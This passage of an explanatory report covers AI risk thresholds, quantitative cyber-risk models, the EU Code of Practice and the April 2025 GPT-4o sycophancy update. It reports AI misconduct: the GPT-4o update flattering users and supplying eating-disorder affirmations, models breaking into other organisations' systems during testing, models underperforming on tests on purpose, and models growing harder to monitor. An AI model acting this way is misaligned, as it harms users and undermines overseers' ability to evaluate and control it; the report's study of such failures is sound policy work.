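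A limit also needs a scope. Airlines measure risk per flight-hour and nuclear operators per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues think a year might suit AI companies, but terrorists may need several years to develop a biological weapon, so a one-year limit could miss the harm. Where AI adds to an existing danger, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk and state it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

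### From a limit on harm to a test of ability

A company can use a risk threshold *directly* by comparing its risk estimate with the threshold before a release and adding safeguards until the estimate is within the threshold. Most industries use their risk thresholds this way.

A company can also use the threshold *indirectly*, to decide in advance which abilities should trigger which safeguards. The release decision then depends on a capability test, which is more reliable than a risk estimate. US nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to decide which general requirements to impose on power plants. For AI, the company sets a risk threshold and models how its AI could cause the harm. It then looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would cross the threshold, and for safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

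In an invented example, a provider decides that its model may raise the expected number of billion-dollar cyberattacks by at most 0.001 a year, or one extra attack in a thousand years. Its risk model contains 50 criminal groups, each with a 10% chance of trying such an attack in any year, so it expects five attempts a year. Without the AI, 0.2% of attempts succeed, which makes 0.01 successful attacks a year. With the AI, 1% succeed, which makes 0.05. The increase is 0.04 a year, forty times the limit.

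The provider then adds safeguards that remove 98% of the rise. This leaves 0.0008, so the model passes. But if the provider underestimated the rise threefold, the true rise is 0.12, the same safeguards leave 0.0024, and the model should have failed. An error of that size is easy to make when nobody has seen the attacks.

To use the limit indirectly, the provider works backwards from it to set capability thresholds. Without safeguards, a model would reach the limit if it raised the groups' success rate from 0.2% to 0.22%. With the 98% safeguards, it would reach the limit at 1.2%. The provider would ask security experts which hacking tasks a model could complete if it raised success to each of these levels, and would use those tasks as the thresholds. A model that failed the easier tasks could be released without the safeguards, while one that passed the harder tasks would need stronger safeguards.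 It is hard to believe that any expert could tell a success rate of 0.20% from one of 0.22%, so in practice the lower threshold would depend largely on judgement.

### The arguments for and against

Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern what society cares about. A company that watches only a model's abilities may guard against a harmless one and overlook a harmful one. Risk thresholds can also make different dangers comparable, since a company can estimate expected deaths from both cyberattacks and biological weapons and divide its safety spending accordingly. Without a common unit, it might unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from the other. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would allow this comparison even without a threshold.

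A limit ties the risk estimate to a decision, so the company can't commission a worrying estimate and then ignore it. Setting the limit first also leaves the company less room to persuade itself afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Both arguments are weaker for voluntary limits, which a company can loosen. Still, an explicit limit at least makes the loosening visible, as Stelling and colleagues point out in their evaluation of safety frameworks. They found that some companies' commitments appeared to have weakened over time without a clear justification.

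The fifth argument is that safety methods for AI change quickly, so a law that prescribes particular ones may soon be out of date. A regulator that sets a risk limit can instead leave companies to find the cheapest or most effective way to meet it. But the regulator then has to check the companies' risk estimates, which takes expertise, and it may have to make its own.

However, estimating the risk is extremely hard, and Koessler and colleagues treat this as the key objection to the thresholds. There are few past incidents to learn from, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. Koessler and colleagues reply that better methods and records of near misses should improve the estimates, and that companies should rely on the thresholds only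 as far as the estimates are reliable. This is sensible, but limiting reliance on the thresholds gives up much of what they were supposed to achieve.

Some critics object that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its makers can neither foresee all the consequences nor take responsibility for them. Koessler and colleagues answer that the law already handles this problem, since causing a harm does not always make someone liable for it. Regulators can define which harms count. They might include large-scale harm from a single event, especially if no downstream company could be held responsible for it, and exclude job losses from automation.

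Risk thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. In the invented example, an analyst who wanted a pass could halve the estimated number of criminal groups, and nobody could easily prove the estimate wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require outside assessors. Companies could also have a different person estimate each step, such as the number of groups or the success rate. This would make it harder for one person to bias the total, though everyone involved may know which answer their employer would prefer.

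Finally, setting the limits requires deciding how much a life is worth, how much future generations matter, and how cautious to be when little is known, and people will disagree about all three. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already settle these questions implicitly whenever they release a model, so an open discussion should start soon. They consider it most legitimate for regulators to set the limits, because the public bears much of the harm and companies have an interest in accepting it.

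Under the 2024 proposal, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Companies should use them mainly to help set capability thresholds, and may also consult them directly before a release. If a risk estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests with outside evaluators. A company could also keep a capability threshold that the estimate suggests is too lax, if it has good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability brings substantial benefits. This flexibility protects against bad estimates, but it also allows the self-serving reasoning that the limits were meant to prevent. Requiring companies to notify a regulator would help, because someone outside the company would then know that it had exceeded its limit.

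### The Seoul commitments and paired indicators

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use it. A company could therefore keep the promise without estimating how likely any harm was.

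Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, tried to make the link between abilities and risk explicit. They start with a risk tolerance, their term for a risk threshold, and translate it into two measurable quantities. A *key risk indicator* is a sign of the level of danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* shows how well the safeguards work, such as how often users get past them. When the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must meet a corresponding value.

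Once a company has chosen any two of these three values, the third follows. In the invented example, the limit is 0.001 and the AI raises the success rate to 1%, so the safeguards must remove at least 97.5% of the rise. In a fictional case from Campos and colleagues, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the company must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. Where nobody can quantify the damage, they would accept a limit stated as the probability of a described event, such as a 10% yearly chance that an AI model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

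They are stricter than Koessler and colleagues in requiring a company whose safeguards fall short to pause development until it has better ones. Yet they admit that linking a test score to a level of risk is still difficult with current methods. A rule this strict could halt a harmless project if the risk estimate is too high, or let a dangerous one continue if it is too low.

### How good are the estimates now?

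Murray, Quarks and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk management organisation, have since made the most detailed public attempt at such estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), they built nine risk models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model combines the number of attackers, the yearly attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. They estimate the chance of success by dividing the attack into steps that must all work.

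The researchers first estimated the damage without AI, using case studies and intelligence on real attacks. For one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, they then used a version of the Delphi technique. Nine of the 43 security experts they approached agreed to take part, and estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. This scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert, so for the full set of scenarios the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of possible yearly losses.

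The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The expected damage fell in the other two, espionage by top-level states and ransomware against large companies, where the simulated experts expected AI tools to slow such skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages, so part of the fall may come from the method.

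The ransomware scenario allowed a direct comparison between human experts and the language model. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average, but the model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the increase in total risk based on the experts' estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on the model's. In the invented example, a threefold error was enough to reverse the decision. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and publish them mainly so that experts can see where they disagree.

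The method may be more useful for comparing safeguards than for enforcing a limit. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts and note that two risk models can give different estimates of the total damage but still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. They also explain that the totals are hard to check because the AI catastrophes these models describe have not happened, whereas insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods.

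Most risk models also treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. If two steps of an attack tend to succeed together, multiplying their separate probabilities makes the attack look less likely than it is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others. They can also include defenders' measures, but each added link needs another estimate that few people can make well.

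Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, went further and compared estimated damage with a possible limit. They started from roughly $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year worldwide, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and estimated what a highly capable model would add under different forms of release. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, a provider would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an open public service would give them. This implies an open public service would add around $67 billion a year. They chose many of the inputs themselves for illustration, so the figures show what an auditor would need to measure and are not a forecast.

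They propose requiring extra safeguards once a provider's model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network from start to finish. No model from before 2026 had done this, but GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The monetary risk estimate helps explain why this ability matters, but the decision to add safeguards depends on the test, which others can repeat. Koessler and colleagues recommended a similar division between risk estimates and capability tests.

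Tests also become less useful as models improve. Murray and colleagues used Cybench as one of their two indicators when, by their count, the best model could complete 55% of it. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled it out because the top score was about 93%, too high to distinguish between the strongest models. A company that ties its safeguards to a benchmark may have to tie them to a different one within a year.

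Quantitative risk modeling is less developed for dangers other than cyberattacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) designed the SaferAI method to also cover biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but they have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. When Anterola and colleagues applied their own approach to biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any numerical estimate.

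### A risk that no model includes

Suppose the provider of the file agent limits permanent data loss to one case per million clean-ups. The agent then makes a locked folder public, which nobody expected. The limit does not apply, because no data are lost. A broader limit on any serious harm to a customer would cover the public folder. But the provider would still have given that failure a probability of zero in its estimate before release, and the agent would have passed.

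The same can happen when a risk model includes the right event but omits one of its causes. The invented cyberattack model assumes that the AI makes attempts more successful but no more common. If the AI also doubled each group's chance of trying, the expected number of attacks would rise by 0.09 instead of 0.04. The 98% safeguards would then leave an increase of 0.0018, almost twice the limit.

A risk estimate that covers only some of the ways an AI system could cause harm is probably too low. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods give a lower bound on risk, whereas enforcing a threshold requires an upper bound. Adding scenarios narrows the gap, but nobody has an objective test for whether enough have been included.

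A safety margin does not solve this. In the invented example, a target of 0.0002 would allow for a fivefold error, but a provider cannot calculate how large a margin it needs for a danger it has not imagined. Campos and colleagues therefore want open-ended red teaming, and want companies to revise their risk models when testers find something unexpected. In their example from biology, analysts might assume that a model can help a would-be attacker only with what it learned in training, then find that it accepts very long inputs, so the attacker can supply the missing knowledge.

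A company can use a limit on acceptable risk to judge a new danger once somebody has found it, but not to find it. Because the limit is already set, the company does not have to decide, with a release date approaching, how much harm it will tolerate.

### Do providers publish numerical limits?

No provider appears to publish a limit that combines a probability with a severity. Stelling and colleagues found none in the twelve safety frameworks they assessed up to late 2025. OpenAI, xAI and a smaller developer, Magic, quantified the harm but gave no maximum probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figures were more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. None of the twelve documented how it decided what risk to accept, and none set a measurable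 target for its safeguards against misuse, such as the highest share of attempts that may get past them.

The cyber thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026 contained no numerical limits either. Google DeepMind's refers to risk, in the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale", but gives no figure. OpenAI's describes abilities, such as automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic had postponed setting a cyber threshold and then dropped the category from the February 2026 version of its policy, though it continued to test for cyber abilities. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a further framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but said its existing *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

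According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some companies instead describe the risk they accept as *marginal risk*, meaning the risk a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The choice of comparison can determine whether a model passes. Suppose a competitor has already released an equally capable model without safeguards, and the criminal groups in the invented example now succeed 1% of the time. The expected number of attacks is five times what it would be without AI, but the provider's own release adds almost nothing to the risk from the competitor's model, so it could pass without safeguards.

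Koessler and colleagues warned that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expected their competitors to. Anthropic's 2025 framework allowed for a version of this. Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer produced systems with dangerous abilities but without equivalent safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI had a similar clause.

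A regulator could prevent this by setting one limit for everybody, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. So far, lawmakers have mainly specified the size of the harm. California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, but sets no maximum probability for them.

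## The EU Code of Practice and what it requires before release

The European Union requires providers of the most advanced AI models to assess their risks, reduce them and explain to a regulator why the remaining risk is acceptable, but it has not set a numerical limit on AI risk either. These duties come from Article 55 of the *EU AI Act*, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 turns them into steps providers can follow before release.

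### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The *Article 55* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the definition, under which a systemic risk is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on these models. The impact may come from a model's reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

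Providers of these models must evaluate them, which includes attacking them to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, release and use. They must also report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on from theft and intrusion. The Article does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties into ten commitments, which make up its Safety and Security chapter. The official text is on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A provider that signs can show compliance with the Act by following the Code, although this is not conclusive proof. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

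### The steps before a release

A signatory first needs a safety framework, which it must finalise at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then identifies the model's risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It reports the result to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

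| Step | What the provider must do | Can it reach a danger nobody has named? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Cover four specified risks and look for others | Partly, if its staff think of one |
| Scenarios and risk modelling | Work out how each risk could lead to harm | Rarely, since the risks are already on the list |
| Evaluations | Test the model, partly without a fixed script | Yes, more directly than any other step |
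| Risk tiers and safety margins | Set limits and leave room for error | No, they deal with the size of known dangers |
| External evaluators | Have independent experts test the model | Sometimes, if they look where the provider did not |
| Model report | Justify the release to the AI Office | No, it records what the other steps found |

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also draw up its own list of other risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, taking past incidents and near misses into account. The Code suggests areas to consider, such as major accidents, privacy and the concentration of power, and lists features that could create risks, including a model's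 access to tools and its number of users.

Each candidate must then fit the legal definition of a systemic risk. One firm losing its accounts would not qualify, but a faulty update might if thousands of firms had stopped keeping backups because they trusted the same file agent. The definition also requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced abilities, and the provider could argue that a much less advanced model would have made its customers just as dependent. A danger can therefore be dropped from the list even after someone has identified it.

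For each risk that stays on the list, the provider writes scenarios, models the paths from the AI to the harm, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate". Accepting words takes into account how poor quantitative estimates are, but it makes a provider's conclusions harder to check. Modelling may reveal a new route to a known harm, but it won't add a harm that the provider left out.

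The rules on evaluations are more demanding. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, for example by giving it tools or training it further, and must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse it. They must also guard against the model underperforming on purpose. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days is a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

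Evaluations must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This goes well beyond what companies had promised in the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed. However, the Code requires this testing only as part of analysing each risk the provider has already identified. Testers exploring cyberattacks might discover that the file agent makes locked folders public, but the Code does not require anyone to explore areas missing from the provider's list. It also sets no minimum amount of open-ended testing.

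To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the provider defines *tiers*, which are measurable levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. These resemble the capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues propose, and the provider may add risk estimates to them. The provider must also leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after the tests, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and users may get around the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

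If a model fails these criteria, the provider may not go ahead with its development, release or use. The provider has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. But the provider also writes the criteria and judges whether the model meets them. The Code's examples of safeguards include releasing a model to a few vetted users first, which would limit the harm from dangers that nobody foresaw, but providers may choose other safeguards.

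Independent evaluators must also test the model, and they must have adequate access, information and time. They may do some of this work inside the company. A provider that searches early but cannot find qualified evaluators may go ahead without them if it allows for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The provider can claim this only if it foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise, finds no meaningful rise in scores on quick benchmarks, and knows of no other change that would make the model more dangerous.

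That exemption avoids unnecessary work on updates such as a smaller version of an old model. It is much less reliable when an update has a fault that nobody expects. The update could still meet all the conditions, because the provider would have no new scenario in mind and might have no benchmark that measures the fault.

The last step is the *model report*, which works much like a safety case. The provider explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and states the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The report also includes the test results, any reports by external evaluators, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let the AI Office judge for itself whether a test measured what the provider believes it measured.

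The provider must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The provider does not need the Office's approval to release the model, so the Office may not see the reasons for a release until the day it happens.

The Code requires less of providers before they use a model internally. They still may not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable, but the full assessment is generally due only before the model goes on the market. Until then, they can mostly rely on lighter tests at points they choose.

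### Who signed, and what the AI Office has done

The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Safety and Security chapter is directly relevant to only a few of the signatories, since most do not make models with systemic risk.

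The Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

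The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as less simple than their title, "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

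Its first serious test came in the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems while the companies were testing them. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. In September a Commission spokesperson said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

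In October the Commission disclosed that the AI Office had sent both companies questions about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises further questions sent in November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

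On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could begin that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The wording of Article 55 seems to support the Commission, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use.

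Both companies had signed the Code, so signing was not enough to prevent the incidents. It is less clear whether following the Code would have prevented them. The Commission has not yet established how closely the companies followed it, and the Code's most thorough assessment comes just before release, which may be too late to prevent harm during testing.

### What 76 experts thought would work

While the Code was being prepared, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed experts on which measures such rules should contain. The survey went to 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, of whom 76 completed it. The respondents rated how well each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of systemic risk, and could mark any measure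 as "not feasible". They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective, across the four risks | Experts who thought it feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | 98% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% | 99% |
| Third-party audits of the model before deployment | 62–87% | 98% |
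| Risk or capability limits set by a third party | 51–78% | 97% |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | 51–84% | 98% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts included third-party audits in their ten measures. At least 91% considered each of the 27 measures feasible. The measures most often considered infeasible were identity checks on customers (9%) and techniques for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge (8%).

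The Code contains some version of all five measures in the table, but its limits are weaker than those the experts rated. The experts were rating limits set by an outside body, such as a regulator, that would halt development or deployment at once. Under the Code, providers set their own tiers. The survey therefore does not show that experts support the version signatories adopted.

The high feasibility figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Experts could mark a measure infeasible if they thought the science was too immature for anyone to implement it robustly. Uuk and colleagues counted everyone who did not mark a measure infeasible as believing it feasible, presumably including people who were unsure or had not thought about it much. Only 24 of the 76 experts wrote comments on feasibility, and some of these were sceptical. For example, several experts doubted that anyone could forecast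 a model's risks before training it.

Even a well-founded judgement that a measure is feasible would not show that it works. Before release, a provider can carry out a risk assessment, as every team in the London clinic study did, and still miss most of the risks that another team would find. Data filtering is also technically feasible, but it failed when one team tried it on gpt-oss.

The effectiveness ratings have a similar problem. The experts had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them, which are the conditions most in doubt in practice. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made the results too optimistic. Only 8% of respondents came from industry, against 17% of the people approached, and industry experts might have known more about the practical obstacles. Uuk and colleagues call for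 evidence on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes, which a survey of opinions cannot provide. The survey is still useful for deciding what to try first, particularly since experts from different fields largely agreed on the top measures.

### Duties to publish, to test and to withhold

American states have regulated mainly by requiring developers to publish information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days and assess catastrophic risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

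Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the audits start only in 2028. Because they are annual, an audit could come months after a model's release. The United States also has a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability, finalized in August 2026. A provider can decline the tests and still release its model.

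Requiring a company to publish its framework lets outsiders compare its promises with its conduct, but publication does not uncover faults in a model. Testing can uncover them, but a company that only has to test may still release the model. A duty to withhold the model forbids that release, but it works only if someone can tell when it applies.

The EU Code mainly emphasizes testing models and, if necessary, withholding them from release. It requires comparatively little public disclosure, since signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The detailed evidence goes to the AI Office, the only body that can read the full reports. Someone who doubts a company's account of its own tests may therefore learn more from the disclosures California requires than from the company's European report.

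### Is the Code too vague, or too burdensome?

The Code requires providers to write an "appropriate" number of scenarios, use "state-of-the-art" methods and leave an "appropriate" safety margin. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, which does not help a company decide how many scenarios to write. Even the sections on company governance need interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a full report, with a detailed checklist, on just one of the ten commitments, which covers who in a company is responsible for managing risk.

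Samwald and colleagues kept the wording loose because AI changes quickly, and they wanted companies and regulators to interpret the Code according to its purpose. A rule that named a particular benchmark might have become useless within a year, as Cybench did. The Code does set exact rules where it can. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. More guidance like the Commission's checklist could settle many of the remaining questions without a change to the Code.

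However, loose wording shifts much of the work to the regulator. If a provider says that its safety margin is appropriate, the AI Office has to know enough about the model to disagree. Uuk also describes an open letter in which several campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office already has the legal power to evaluate models, but with 36 people in its evaluation unit, it probably cannot evaluate every important release.

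Other critics may find the Code too demanding. A signatory has to test for four specified risks and any others it identifies, and pay for evaluators. It also has to document its methods, keep those documents for at least ten years, and usually update the report on its most capable models every six months. This work could delay a release or take staff away from research that would do more for safety.

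The Commission replies that signing reduces the administrative burden compared with proving compliance in other ways. That may well be true, but it does not show that the duties are worth the burden they impose. That burden is limited because the safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models and providers need not repeat assessments that are still valid. Companies also may not need a separate framework for each jurisdiction. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the EU Code and California's SB 53 in a single document. Smaller companies may give less detail in their model reports and can ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation, but they still have to assess the same four risks.

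## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a fault the tests were not designed to find

In April 2025, three months before the EU Code appeared, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The update had done well in most of its tests, but it made the model far too eager to please. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them.

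According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

### Release and rollback

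OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Staff monitored the model over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first and much shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

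The new system prompt was a stopgap. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than further training does. The rollback was more thorough, but it could not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the restored version, from March, also had problems with sycophancy.

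### What each check showed

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to a model separately, then combines them into one release candidate. The candidate goes through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it involves | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
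| Safety evaluations | Mainly tests of whether a malicious user could do harm, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure that OpenAI reports |
| Small user trial | A few users get the new version, and OpenAI compares their ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

The offline evaluations included tests of behaviour, but none measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested for harm by users who intended it, whereas this fault harmed the users themselves. OpenAI also had tests for deception and for *hallucination*, in which a model presents invented information as fact, but it used these more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

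The user trial was an *A/B test*, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. It used measures such as how often users clicked thumbs-up. But OpenAI had also trained the update on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If people click thumbs-up when a model flatters them, training on those clicks makes the model more flattering, and the flattering model then does well in the trial, so the trial was poor evidence that the training had gone well.

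Only the spot checks, which OpenAI's staff call "vibe checks", revealed a possible problem. Testers can do these checks without naming a danger in advance. A few expert testers felt uneasy about the update, but its test scores were good and trial users were satisfied. Managers released it, mainly because of the positive signals from the trial, and OpenAI has since called that decision wrong. The testers had no measurements to counter the trial results, and OpenAI's procedure for reviewing general behaviour was less formal than its procedure for severe risks.

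Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to The Decoder's summary of a later New York Times investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's behaviour found the candidate, known internally as "HH", too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. Managers overruled the team because users of HH came back more often. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

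Both accounts could be accurate if the testers and the behaviour team were different people, but in that case OpenAI's version leaves out the more important warning. OpenAI's version is otherwise unusually frank. The software developer Willison (2025), who had found the company's first explanation thin, compared the second to a good engineering report on a system failure. In both accounts, people inside OpenAI had doubts before the release, but the company gave more weight to the numbers.

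### Why each change looked harmless alone

OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The scores combine several *reward signals*, which can reflect whether an answer is correct, safe, helpful or popular with users. Changing the weight of one signal can change the model's behaviour.

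The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a new reward signal. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

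An invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and the main signal scores a candid answer 10 points above a flattering one. A new signal adds 6 points to the flattering answer's score, and a second change adds another 6. The candid answer still scores 4 points higher with either change alone, but the flattering answer scores 2 points higher with both, so training pushes the model towards flattery. Real training is more gradual, but tests of the separate changes could still miss the problem.

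This may explain how the fault arose, but not why OpenAI missed it. The company also tested the combined model, but its offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy there either.

### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

One view is that nobody could have foreseen the fault. It seems to have come from changes interacting, though each looked like an improvement, and OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle. OpenAI also says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had seen a year earlier. This made flattery more dangerous than it would be in a coding tool.

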